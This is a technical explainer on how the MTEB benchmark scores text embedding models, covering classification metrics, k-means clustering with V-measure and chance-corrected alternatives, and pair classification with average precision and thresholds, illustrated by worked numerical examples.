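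Wrong labels are another source of error that repetition cannot remove. If 5% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, a classifier that is right on 90% of the texts scores 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 86%, and one that is right on 92% scores 87.8%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.8. Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful, because they can favour a model that makes the same mistakes. In training, if a class has only eight examples, one wrong label affects an eighth of the data for that class.

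Many datasets in the catalogue have a second version that corrects errors in the original. Correcting a set of Bengali drama reviews, for example, reduced it from 11,807 reviews to 10,092. The old versions stay in the catalogue, which is one reason it lists 472 classification tasks. Banking77 appears at least three times, as the original, a corrected version and a machine translation into Vietnamese.

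### Accuracy, F1 and average precision

Accuracy is the usual main metric, but it can be high for a useless classifier if one class is much larger than the other. In the original version of the Bengali reviews, 8,500 of the 11,807 are positive, so a classifier that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 72%. MTEB uses F1 as the main metric for this dataset.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts assigned to a class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class that the classifier finds). With TP for correct assignments to the class, FP for wrong ones and FN for the members it missed, the formula is

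$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The classifier that always predicts "positive" has an F1 of 0.84 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, which gives a macro F1 of 0.42.

Average precision depends on the order of the predictions and does not use the 0.5 threshold. The evaluator sorts the texts by their predicted probability of belonging to the class of interest, computes the precision at the rank of each true member, and averages these values.

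All three metrics can disagree. Suppose a test set has 20 comments, of which 3 are toxic, and three classifiers give these results:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranks the toxic comments 1st, 2nd and 3rd, but flags the top nine | 70% | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| B ranks them 1st, 8th and 15th, and flags only the top one | 90% | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| C gives every comment the same low probability and flags none | 85% | 0.46 | 0.15 |

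Accuracy puts the useless classifier C ahead of A. Macro F1 puts C last, but it also puts B ahead of A, even though A ranks the comments perfectly and only its threshold is wrong. A would suit a moderator who reads the comments from the top of the list, while B suits a system that automatically deletes flagged comments and must not delete harmless ones.

Few-shot training makes A's kind of error more likely. The training set has equal numbers from each class, so half of its comments are toxic, compared with 15% in the test set. If a comment has a 0.7 probability of being toxic in the balanced data, its odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Adjusting for the rarity of toxic comments in the test set multiplies the odds by 0.15/0.85, which gives 0.41, or a probability of 0.29. The protocol doesn't make this adjustment, so the classifier still flags the comment. On imbalanced datasets, an encoder's accuracy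 can therefore be lower than the share of the largest class even when it separates the classes fairly well. Comparing the accuracy with that share and checking the F1 in the same result file would identify such cases. The package can now also save individual predictions, according to MTEB's version 2 announcement, so an evaluator can check which classes the probe confuses.

### More training data or nearest neighbours

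An evaluator could instead train the probe on the whole training set. This would measure how well a linear boundary can separate the classes. A few-shot probe also measures how well the classifier can find that boundary from only a few examples, and the two probes can rank encoders differently.

A simplified model shows how. Assume that the averages of two classes are a distance δ apart, and that texts within a class vary around their average in d directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The classifier draws n texts per class and assigns each test text to the nearer of the two sample averages, which is roughly what the logistic regression does with short vectors. Its expected accuracy is approximately

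$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2/2}{\sqrt{\left(\delta^2+2d/n\right)\left(1+1/(2n)\right)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 2d/n is the noise in the estimated direction between the classes. It grows with the number of directions and shrinks with the number of training texts.

| Encoder | δ | d | Accuracy, 8 texts per class | Accuracy, 1,000 texts per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
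| X | 4 | 768 | 70% | 97% |
| Y | 2.5 | 20 | 82% | 89% |

Encoder X separates the classes more widely than encoder Y, but the difference is spread among hundreds of irrelevant directions, and eight texts per class are too few for a logistic regression to find it. Y's smaller separation is easier to learn from so few examples, so MTEB would score Y higher. That ranking would suit a company with fifty labelled emails, but one with ten thousand would do better with X.

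The example shows that the order can change, but real embeddings are less tidy, so it doesn't show that this happens often. The nearest evidence is about smaller datasets in general. When Enevoldsen and colleagues replaced the tasks of MTEB(eng, v1) with faster variants, the models' average scores stayed in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. But that result pools all the task families, and the comparison was not about the number of training texts per class. A user with plenty of labelled data should run a full-data probe on the two or three best candidates, which takes little computation because each text needs embedding only once.

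A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN) does not learn any weights. It finds the k training texts closest to the test text and predicts the most common class among them. This tests whether texts of the same class lie near each other, which is closer to what search and clustering need. However, kNN cannot learn to ignore irrelevant directions, so they reduce its accuracy even when it has plenty of training data. For encoder X, the squared distance between two texts averages about 1,536 if they share a class and only 16 more if they don't. The squared distances from one test text vary by about 70, so many of its nearest neighbours belong to the wrong class. For Y, the gap is about 6 and the variation about 11, so more of the nearest neighbours belong to the right class. kNN would therefore favour Y, while a full-data probe trained on the same 1,000 texts per class would favour X.

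### Texts with several labels

MTEB uses kNN for multi-label tasks, where a text can have several labels, such as both joy and surprise. The evaluator draws a training set with about 8 examples of each label and embeds it. For each test text, the classifier finds the five nearest training texts and assigns every label that most of them have. As with ordinary classification, the evaluator repeats this ten times and averages the scores. One kNN classifier handles all the labels, whereas logistic regression would need a separate model for each.

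Of the eleven tasks in MTEB's *MultilabelClassification*, nine have accuracy as the main metric and two, both Dutch, have F1. Accuracy is strict here because it counts a prediction only if the whole set of labels is correct. One of the tasks assigns 21 subject labels to EU laws. A classifier that was right on each label 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 21 right for only 0.95²¹ = 34% of the laws. This is much of the reason multi-label scores look so poor. The twelve models that Enevoldsen and colleagues tested, all from before 2025, averaged between 14.6 and 22.9 on the five multi-label tasks of MTEB(Multilingual), while the best averaged 64.9 on the 43 ordinary classification tasks. A classifier can therefore get most individual labels right and still score 20. F1 gives credit for those labels, so it is the better metric for users who can tolerate a missing label.

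## Clustering with k-means and V-measure

Clustering tasks have no training labels. The evaluator groups the embeddings with k-means, which uses only the distances between them, and then compares the groups with labels such as the subject areas of scientific papers or the forums where Reddit posts appeared.

### How k-means works

To sort texts into k clusters, the algorithm goes through these steps:

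1. Choose k starting points, called centres.
2. Assign every text to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the texts assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no text changes cluster.

This reduces the within-cluster sum of squares, where μ_j is the centre of cluster K_j:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i\in K_j}\lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

K-means uses ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so if the embeddings and centres all have length 1, the nearest centre is also the one with the highest cosine similarity.

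No step can increase the sum, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a grouping that is not the best one. Suppose class A has texts at (−5, 1), (0, 1) and (5, 1), and class B has texts at (−5, −1), (0, −1) and (5, −1). With k = 2, different starting centres lead to three different results:

| Starting centres | Final clusters | Sum of squares | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | Class A and class B | 100 | 1 |
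| (−5, 1) and (5, −1) | Two clusters of three, each a 2-to-1 mixture | 38.7 | 0.08 |
| (−5, 1) and (0, 1) | The two texts on the left, and the other four | 31 | 0 |

All three groupings are stable: another round of steps 2 and 3 changes nothing. The grouping that matches the labels has the highest sum of squares because the classes are long and thin. An evaluator who tried all three starts and kept the grouping with the lowest sum would report a V-measure of 0. If the classes were compact and well separated, the grouping that matches the labels would usually have the lowest sum.

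MTEB uses a variant called mini-batch k-means. Each round, it assigns only a small batch of texts, rather than all of them, and moves each centre part of the way towards the texts it receives. The step shrinks as the centre accumulates texts, which makes the centre a running average. For example, a centre at (0, 0) that has already received nine texts moves to (1, 0) when it receives a tenth at (10, 0). Mini-batch k-means takes much less time on a large collection, but the final clusters are usually slightly worse.

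### Batch size, starting centres and restarts

Muennighoff and colleagues set k to the number of different labels in the data and give a batch size of 32. A later clustering script for LLM2Vec, a method for turning language models into encoders, runs the same procedure with batches of 500 in a copy on Hugging Face. The default batch size in scikit-learn's *MiniBatchKMeans* is 1,024.

With 100 labels and batches of 32, a centre receives a text in only about one batch in three, so its early position depends heavily on a few texts. With batches of 500, it receives about five per batch. Batch size also affects when the algorithm stops. By default, scikit-learn ends the run after ten consecutive batches without improvement, which is 320 texts with batches of 32 and 5,000 with batches of 500. Small batches can therefore end the run before the centres have settled.

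The LLM2Vec script leaves the remaining settings at the library's defaults, which choose the starting centres with k-means++. This method picks the first centre at random from the texts and each later one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre so far, which spreads the centres out. In the example above, if the first centre is (0, 1), the squared distances to the other five texts add up to 112, and the text at (0, −1) contributes only 4. The start that recovers the two classes would then have a probability of under 4%, compared with 20% under purely random selection. The method helps with compact clusters but makes the correct result less likely here.

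A restart runs k-means again from different starting centres and keeps the better result. With k-means++, scikit-learn uses only one set of starting centres by default, so the result depends more on chance. In scikit-learn's text example, *plot document clustering*, k-means runs once for each of five seeds, and some seeds can produce clusters of very unequal size. That example uses word counts, where a centre can get stuck on one isolated text. Embeddings are much less sparse, so the problem is probably milder for them.

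Chance can affect two encoders' scores differently even when k-means uses the same seed for both. In classification, using the same training texts for both encoders largely prevents this. K-means++ may pick the same first text as a centre for both, but its choice of later centres depends on each encoder's own distances. Averaging over several sets of texts reduces this noise, and an evaluator who doubts a small gap can rerun k-means with other seeds using little compute, because the texts don't have to be embedded again.

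### Homogeneity, completeness and V-measure

K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so accuracy doesn't work as a metric. V-measure avoids this problem by measuring how much information the clusters give about the labels, and vice versa. It combines homogeneity and completeness. Scikit-learn's *Clustering text documents using k-means* defines homogeneity as the extent to which each cluster contains members of only one class, and completeness as the extent to which members of one class end up in the same cluster.

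Both use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With n texts, of which n_c belong to class c, the entropy of the classes is

$$H(C)=-\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\log_2\frac{n_c}{n}$$

For two equal classes this is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The conditional entropy H(C|K) is the uncertainty about a text's class that remains once its cluster is known. If cluster k has n_k texts, of which n_ck belong to class c, then

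$$H(C\mid K)=-\sum_k\sum_c \frac{n_{ck}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{ck}}{n_k}$$

H(K) and H(K|C) are the same quantities with classes and clusters swapped. Homogeneity h and completeness c are the shares of the uncertainty that disappear, and V-measure is their harmonic mean:

$$h=1-\frac{H(C\mid K)}{H(C)},\qquad c=1-\frac{H(K\mid C)}{H(K)},\qquad V=\frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

In the second row of the table above, six texts form two classes of three, and each of the two clusters holds a 2-to-1 mixture. The classes have an entropy of 1 bit. Within each cluster, the class entropy is −(2/3)log₂(2/3) − (1/3)log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits, so homogeneity is 1 − 0.918 = 0.082. Completeness is the same by symmetry, and V is 0.08. The score is close to zero even though two thirds of the texts are in the cluster where their class has the majority.

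Even for better groupings, V-measure is well below the share of texts placed correctly. With two equal classes and 90% of the texts in the right cluster, it is 0.53. This helps explain why clustering scores look low. In the 2022 results, the best average over the eleven English clustering datasets was 43.7 out of 100.

The supervised SimCSE model, which had scored high on STS but poorly on retrieval, also did poorly on clustering, scoring 33.4. MPNet scored 43.7, about the same as ST5-XXL, a model almost 50 times its size. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that MPNet's varied training data gave it coherent distances across many topics, while SimCSE, trained on a single dataset, may have produced incoherent distances for unfamiliar topics.

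### Scores that a random grouping can get

Now put each of the six texts in a cluster of its own. Every cluster contains only one class, so homogeneity is 1. For completeness, H(K) = log₂6 = 2.585 and H(K|C) = log₂3 = 1.585, which gives 1 − 1.585/2.585 = 0.387. The V-measure is

$$V=\frac{2\cdot 1\cdot 0.387}{1+0.387}\approx 0.56$$

This grouping puts every text in its own cluster, and it scores seven times as high as the 2-to-1 mixtures because small clusters are pure by default and completeness doesn't fall to zero to offset that. V-measure has no correction for chance, which would subtract the score an uninformative grouping would get.

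The score of this useless grouping, with one cluster per text, also depends on the number of texts. With 2,048 texts in two equal classes, V falls from 0.56 to 0.17.

An encoder can't exploit this directly in MTEB, because k equals the number of labels. But the same effect appears when a dataset has many labels and few texts for each. The following table gives the approximate V-measure of a random grouping when all classes and clusters have the same size:

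| Labels and clusters | Texts | V-measure of a random grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,048 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 2,048 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 20,480 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2,048 | 0.37 |

In the last row, each cluster has about 20 texts, and there are 100 possible labels. A cluster can look informative just because two texts from the same class land in it by chance. A score of 0.40 would be respectable with 10 labels but almost worthless with 100 labels and 2,048 texts.

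Even if chance played no role, scores would not be comparable across datasets with different numbers of classes. With 90% of the texts in the right cluster and the errors spread evenly, V is 0.53 for two classes and 0.79 for twenty. With more classes, there is more uncertainty about which class a text belongs to, and the same error rate leaves a smaller share of it unresolved. Comparing a model's scores on two datasets is therefore of little use for judging which one it clusters better.

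### Adjusted Rand index and adjusted mutual information

Two other metrics do correct for chance. The Rand index is the share of text pairs on which the clusters and the labels agree, either by keeping the pair together or by keeping it apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the value expected from random clusters of the same sizes:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\mathrm{RI}-E[\mathrm{RI}]}{1-E[\mathrm{RI}]}$$

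Random assignments have an expected ARI of 0, as a copy of a scikit-learn example, Debian's *plot_document_clustering.py*, notes.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the same correction to mutual information, I = H(C) − H(C|K), the number of bits that the clusters reveal about the classes:

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{\tfrac12\left(H(C)+H(K)\right)-E[I]}$$

V-measure is the same fraction without E[I]. On the six texts, the metrics give these results:

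| Clusters | V-measure | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two classes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two 2-to-1 mixtures | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Six clusters of one text | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

The mixtures score below zero because they are worse than the average random split. Of the 20 ways to choose three of the six texts for the first cluster, two reproduce the classes exactly, and the other 18 give 2-to-1 mixtures.

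ARI and AMI differ in the weight they give to large classes. ARI counts pairs of texts, and a class of 1,000 texts has 499,500 pairs, while a class of 10 has 45. A model can therefore get a high ARI by clustering the large classes well, even if it scatters the small ones. AMI depends less on the large classes, so it suits datasets with many small topics.

There is still a decent case for keeping V-measure as the main metric. Its two parts show what went wrong, since low homogeneity means clusters mix classes and low completeness means classes are split up. Keeping it also makes new results comparable with those already published for the same version of a task. Switching to AMI would rarely change the order of two models on one dataset, because k and the number of texts are the same for both. If the random score V₀ is also the same, AMI = (V − V₀)/(1 − V₀), which preserves the order.

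But the correction does matter for averages over datasets. On the dataset with 100 labels and 2,048 texts, where V₀ is 0.37, V-measures of 0.60 and 0.65 become AMIs of 0.37 and 0.44, so a lead of 5 points becomes one of 8. On the ten-label dataset, the lead would barely change. An average of V-measures therefore gives less weight to differences on datasets where chance accounts for much of the score.

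MTEB recently added adjusted mutual information (AMI) to its clustering results alongside V-measure, according to a copy of its release notes on SourceForge. The maintainers added it after reviewing a new task, HumanConceptsClustering, whose source paper uses AMI as its main metric. Their tests check that perfect labels score near 1 and that random labels get an AMI near 0. V-measure remains the main metric for tasks in MTEB's clustering catalogue, but AMI is the better choice for comparing scores across datasets when the result files include it.

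### The faster protocol

The original protocol splits a dataset into several sets in advance, embeds all of them, clusters each one separately and averages the V-measures. Embedding takes most of the time. Enevoldsen and colleagues replaced this with the following procedure:

1. Draw a subsample of the texts, usually 4%, keeping the proportions of the classes.
2. Embed the subsample once.
3. Draw ten sets from the embedded texts. A text can appear in more than one set.
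4. Run k-means on each set and average the ten V-measures.

MMTEB compared the two protocols on nine English tasks and 13 models of various sizes. The new protocol was 16 times faster on average, and its model rankings had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.96 with those of the old protocol. For Reddit S2S and StackExchange, the sample size was 32,768 texts instead of 4% of the dataset.

| Task | Speed-up | Rank correlation | Correlation of significant ranks |
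|---|---|---|---|
| Biorxiv P2P | 31.5× | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Biorxiv S2S | 14.3× | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Medrxiv P2P | 21.5× | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Medrxiv S2S | 8.4× | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Reddit P2P | 22.8× | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Reddit S2S | 11.7× | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| StackExchange P2P | 20.2× | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| StackExchange S2S | 9.6× | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| TwentyNewsgroups | 5.0× | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Average | 16.1× | 0.96 | 0.92 |

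The P2P tasks gained more than their S2S counterparts, as one would expect, because longer texts take longer to embed.

Rankings of 13 models can differ and still have a correlation of 0.97, for example if one model moves three places and three others move one place each. The models' wide range of sizes also makes agreement easier, since even a crude test can separate a very small encoder from a very large one. Agreement would probably be lower among the ten best models on a leaderboard.

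The last column accounts for whether the differences between models are statistically significant. Its average of 0.92 is good, but the value is only 0.74 for Reddit P2P and 0.82 for Medrxiv P2P. On Reddit P2P, the two protocols put the models' average scores in nearly the same order, but their results match less well on which differences are significant. The faster protocol therefore works nearly as well for a rough ranking, but is less reliable for showing that a new model beats its closest rival on Reddit P2P.

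Reusing texts also makes the ten scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose the choice of subsample and the choice of set within it each move a model's score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The ten scores then have a standard deviation of about 1 point, which suggests a standard error of 1/√10 = 0.32 for their mean. But all ten share the same subsample, so the true standard error is √(1 + 0.1) = 1.05. Comparing models on the same subsample removes some of this error. To measure the rest, an evaluator has to draw a new subsample and embed it.

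Subsampling affects small classes most, because a class of 50 texts has only two left at 4%. If the new sets are smaller than the old ones, the part of the V-measure due to chance also rises. A high rank correlation doesn't rule this out, because a shift that affects every model equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Scores from the old and new versions of a task are therefore not interchangeable.

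### Hierarchical labels

Some datasets have labels at several levels. For example, an arXiv paper might belong to physics and, within physics, to astrophysics. The original MTEB could handle only one level at a time, so such datasets either became several tasks or lost their finer labels. MTEB now has hierarchical tasks, including ones for arXiv. Enevoldsen and colleagues also converted two Norwegian datasets, SNL and VG, from flat to hierarchical tasks.

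The evaluator repeats the procedure for each level, with k equal to the number of labels at that level. If there are 8 main fields and 100 subfields, k-means makes 8 clusters and then starts afresh to make 100, which don't have to fit inside the 8. An encoder could therefore do well at both levels even if the fine clusters of astrophysics papers cut across the coarse clusters. A user who needs a consistent tree of topics would have to test for that separately.

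Chance raises V-measure more when there are many labels, so a higher score for subfields than for fields is not evidence that the encoder distinguishes subfields better.

### What k-means assumes about the data

**The number of clusters is known.** The benchmark gives k-means the correct k, but a company sorting its customer emails seldom knows how many topics they contain. Choosing the wrong k can lower V substantially. If k-means splits each of two equal classes into two equal, pure clusters, homogeneity is 1 but completeness is only 0.5, so V is 0.67. Giving every encoder the correct k removes this problem from the comparison, which is sensible for a benchmark, but the scores then don't measure how easily a user could find k.

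A user without labels might compare values of k with an internal measure such as the silhouette coefficient, which measures whether texts are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The coefficient depends on the same distances as k-means, so it can be high for compact clusters unrelated to the topics the user cares about.

**K-means assumes that clusters are roughly round and of similar spread.** The scikit-learn user guide (in a copy at TU Dortmund) describes k-means as a method for separating samples into groups of equal variance. The long, thin classes in the six-text example break this assumption. A logistic regression would easily separate them by the second coordinate, but the grouping with the lowest sum of squares has a V-measure of 0.

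Rescaling can fix this case. If the evaluator divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, the sum of squares becomes 6 for the correct grouping, 7.3 for the 2-to-1 mixtures and 7.5 for the third grouping. The correct grouping now has the lowest sum, and the V-measure rises from 0 to 1 even though the rescaled embeddings contain the same information.

Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem. Suppose k is 3, one class has 800 texts and the other two have 100 each. Splitting the large class in half reduces the sum of squares by about 509σ², where σ² is its variance in the direction of the split. Merging the two small classes increases the sum by 50d², where d is the distance between their averages. This incorrect grouping therefore has a lower sum than the correct one whenever d is below about 3.2σ. At these distances, a boundary halfway between the small classes could still separate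 up to 94% of their texts correctly if they have the same spread σ. The incorrect grouping has a V-measure of 0.59.

V-measure compares clusters with one set of labels as if it were the only correct grouping, but many collections can be grouped in several reasonable ways. For example, if half the reviews of each product are positive, an encoder whose clusters match sentiment perfectly gets a V-measure of 0 when the labels are products and 1 when they are sentiments.

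MTEB's catalogue lists many clustering labels as "derived", meaning that they come from the structure of the data, such as the section of a website. These labels reflect how a publisher or author needed to file a text. Some datasets exclude texts that fit more than one category. BigPatentClustering has nine categories and includes only patents that belong to a single one. For WikiClustering, a set of Wikipedia tasks in 14 languages, Enevoldsen and colleagues removed articles with more than one main topic and topics with only one article. These exclusions make the labels less ambiguous, but a user's own collection will usually include texts that fit two topics.

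An instruction given to an encoder can specify the grouping a benchmark uses, such as topic or sentiment. On the 17 clustering tasks of MTEB(Multilingual), multilingual-e5-large scored 42.9 and its instruction-tuned version scored 51.5 (both models predate 2025). This gain of 8.6 points was larger than the gains on classification (5.0) and retrieval (3.0). Some of it may come from the additional training rather than the instructions, but a large effect on clustering makes sense because k-means has no labels to indicate which grouping is correct.

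### Other algorithms and fewer dimensions

A user may prefer an algorithm that assumes less than k-means about the shape and number of clusters. HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparse ones, determines the number of clusters from the data and leaves outliers unassigned. Users often reduce the number of dimensions first with a method such as UMAP, which is designed to keep near neighbours close together.

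*Performance benchmarks*, from the embedding-clustering library EVoC, compares k-means, UMAP followed by HDBSCAN, and EVoC's own algorithm on the same vectors. It runs each algorithm several times per dataset, and the datasets include CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 images in 100 classes. The comparison holds the embeddings fixed and varies the algorithm, whereas MTEB fixes the algorithm and varies the embeddings. An evaluator could combine the two by running each encoder with each algorithm. If one encoder leads with k-means and another with HDBSCAN, the k-means ranking is a poor basis for choosing an encoder for a system that uses HDBSCAN.

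Such a comparison needs a rule for scoring outliers. Suppose there are two classes of equal size, and HDBSCAN puts half of each into a pure cluster and leaves the other half unassigned. If the evaluator scores only the assigned texts, V is 1. If the unassigned texts count as a third cluster, V is 0.40. The first rule rewards an algorithm for skipping difficult texts, so a result should include the share of texts it covers.

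Reducing dimensions before clustering can help or harm k-means. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance, which helps if those directions separate the topics and the rest are noise. In the example with six texts, 94% of the variance is in the first coordinate, which doesn't distinguish the classes at all. PCA down to one dimension would keep that coordinate and discard the one that does. UMAP depends less on overall variance, but its settings and random seed add another source of variation to the score. An evaluator who uses either method should choose the settings on separate data and apply the same procedure to every encoder.

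## Pair classification by similarity and average precision

Pair classification tests whether an encoder gives matching pairs of texts a higher similarity than non-matching pairs. Matching texts are usually duplicates or paraphrases. The evaluator trains no classifier, so the score depends directly on the similarities.

### The procedure on five pairs

1. Embed both texts of every pair.
2. Compute the similarity of the two vectors.
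3. Sort all the pairs from most to least similar.
4. Compute average precision (AP) from the order of the labels.

Suppose a shop has five pairs of customer questions, including the parcel and egg texts from the first section. In each row, the last four columns show the result if the evaluator counts that pair and all the pairs above it as duplicates.

| Pair | Cosine | Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
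|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" / "My package has not arrived." | 0.96 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "How do I cancel my order?" / "How do I change my order?" | 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "I forgot my password." / "How can I reset my login?" | 0.81 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Do you deliver to Norway?" / "Do you have a shop in Oslo?" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
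| "Where is my parcel?" / "How long do I boil an egg?" | 0.00 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* defines AP as a weighted mean of the precisions P, where each weight is the increase in recall R since the previous threshold:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Recall rises only at the first and third pairs, by 0.5 each time, so AP is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.67 = 0.83. Some software joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines instead, which gives 0.79 here. Scikit-learn does not interpolate because doing so can make the score too high, although it lowers the score in this example.

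Pair classification ranks all the pairs in one list, so the similarities have to be comparable across topics. Suppose an encoder gives one question's duplicate 0.9 and its non-duplicate 0.8, and another question's duplicate 0.7 and its non-duplicate 0.6. Each duplicate scores higher than the non-duplicate for the same question, so mean average precision, which scores every query's list separately, would be 1. In the combined list the labels are 1, 0, 1, 0, and AP is 0.83. An encoder can therefore be good at search and still get a lower score on pair classification.

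### Choosing a threshold

The best F1 in the table is 0.80, which any threshold between 0.60 and 0.81 gives. Muennighoff and colleagues report accuracy, F1, precision and recall at the best threshold in addition to AP. A Stack Exchange answer, *mteb mmteb dataset and metric to determine threshold for pair classification*, quotes the code that finds the threshold for accuracy. The code sorts the test pairs by similarity, tries the midpoint between each similarity and the next, and keeps the threshold with the highest accuracy on those same pairs. Only one of the original benchmark's three English datasets has a development set, so the other two have none on which to choose a threshold.

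A threshold chosen this way partly fits chance patterns in the test set. If an encoder put the five pairs in a random order, its best F1 would still average 0.70. The effect shrinks with more data. When half the pairs are duplicates, random similarities have an average best accuracy of about 56% on 100 pairs and 50.6% on 10,000, so choosing the threshold this way inflates the score only slightly on a large dataset.

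Average precision (AP) needs no threshold, which makes it the better metric for comparing encoders. But a company that wants to merge duplicate support tickets automatically needs a threshold, and AP doesn't provide one. The best threshold also depends on whether it is chosen to maximize accuracy or F1. In an example from Sentence Transformers' *Evaluation*, all-mpnet-base-v2, a model from before 2025, has an AP of 0.76 on 1,000 pairs of Quora questions. Its accuracy is highest (81.6%) at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.835, while its F1 is highest (0.753) at a threshold of 0.772.

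The precision, recall and Matthews correlation in that example imply that 322 of the 1,000 pairs are duplicates. The F1 threshold correctly flags 283 of them and wrongly flags 147 other pairs, so its accuracy is 81.4%. The two thresholds are 0.06 apart but differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, and a slightly different sample could easily have moved the best threshold.

The share of duplicates matters much more. The F1 threshold flags 22% of the non-duplicates, and its precision is 66% because duplicates are so common in this sample. If only 1% of a company's ticket pairs were duplicates and the similarities were otherwise distributed in the same way, the precision would be

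$$\frac{0.01\cdot 0.879}{0.01\cdot 0.879+0.99\cdot 0.217}\approx 0.04$$

and 24 of every 25 merges would be wrong.

A user should therefore label pairs from their own data in realistic proportions, choose the threshold on one part and measure precision and recall on the rest. In the metric-learn library, for example, the *_PairsClassifierMixin* class has a method that sets the threshold on separate validation pairs. If merges are hard to undo, a minimum precision is a more sensible target than the best F1. The user also has to repeat this process after changing encoders, because cosine values are not comparable between models.

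### The score of random similarities

In a random order, the expected precision at every rank is the share of positive pairs, so AP is also close to that share. For n pairs with m positives, the exact average is

$$E[\mathrm{AP}]=r+(1-r)\,\frac{H_n}{n},\qquad r=\frac{m-1}{n-1},\qquad H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

For the five customer pairs, this gives 0.59, well above the share of 0.40, because chance has a large effect in tiny datasets. For the Quora sample, it gives 0.33, close to the share of 0.32.

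An AP of 0.50 would thus be poor on a dataset where 40% of the pairs are positive and quite good on one where 10% are. Subtracting the share of positive pairs, p, from the AP and dividing the result by 1 − p sets the chance level to about 0 on any large dataset. The two scores then become 0.17 and 0.44.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) has a chance level of 0.5 regardless of the share of positive pairs. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of negative pairs wrongly classified as positive as the threshold varies. AUC equals the probability that a random positive pair has a higher similarity than a random negative one. In the example, the first duplicate has a higher similarity than all three negatives and the second has a higher similarity than two, so AUC is 5/6 = 0.83, which is the same as AP by coincidence.

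Now suppose each of the three negatives were replaced by ten negative pairs with nearly the same similarity. In ranked order, the labels would be 1, then ten zeros, 1, then twenty zeros. AUC would still be 50/60 = 0.83, but AP would fall to (1 + 2/12)/2 = 0.58. The encoder is no worse, but a threshold low enough to accept both positives would now also accept ten negatives.

AUC doesn't depend on the share of positives, so it can look excellent when positives are rare. The validation split of MTEB's *SprintDuplicateQuestions PairClassification* has 101,000 pairs but only 1,000 different first questions, an average of 101 pairs per question. Suppose one pair in 101 is a duplicate, and an encoder ranks 1,000 of the 100,000 negatives above all the duplicates and the rest below them. AUC is then 0.99 and AP is 0.31. A user reading the list from the top would see 1,000 wrong pairs before the first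 duplicate, which AP reflects far better than AUC. AUC is more useful for checking whether a difference in scores between two datasets comes only from their shares of positives.

### Cosine, dot product and two distances

The 2022 benchmark computes the metrics with four similarity functions: cosine similarity, the dot product, Euclidean distance and Manhattan distance. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates:

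$$d_1(a,b)=\sum_i |a_i-b_i|$$

Smaller distances mean more similar texts, so the software has to reverse the order. Sentence Transformers does this by negating the distance.

For vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine, and the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. These three functions therefore always sort pairs in the same order and give the same AP. Manhattan distance can give a different one. In this table, the first two pairs consist of vectors of length 1, and the third is the first pair with its second vector doubled:

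| Pair | Cosine | Dot product | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| (1, 0) and (0.946, 0.324) | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (1.6, 1.2) | 0.960 | 1.920 | 1.08 | 1.40 |

Manhattan distance is the only function that ranks the second pair as more similar than the first, because the second pair's vectors differ mostly in one coordinate. Doubling a vector in the third pair leaves the cosine unchanged but makes that pair the most similar by dot product and the least similar by either distance. The four functions can therefore produce four different scores for a model that does not normalise its embeddings.

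### Which similarity counts in MTEB

In 2022, MTEB's main metric for pair classification was AP with cosine similarity. The current package instead uses the metric specified in each task's metadata. In February 2026, MTEB's catalogue listed 47 *PairClassification* tasks, 43 with "max_ap" as the main metric and four with "max_accuracy". The catalogue does not define these terms, but "max_ap" almost certainly means the highest AP among the similarity functions, because AP has no threshold to maximise over. The Sentence Transformers evaluator uses the model's own similarity function unless the user asks for others, so the two tools can report different APs for the same embeddings.

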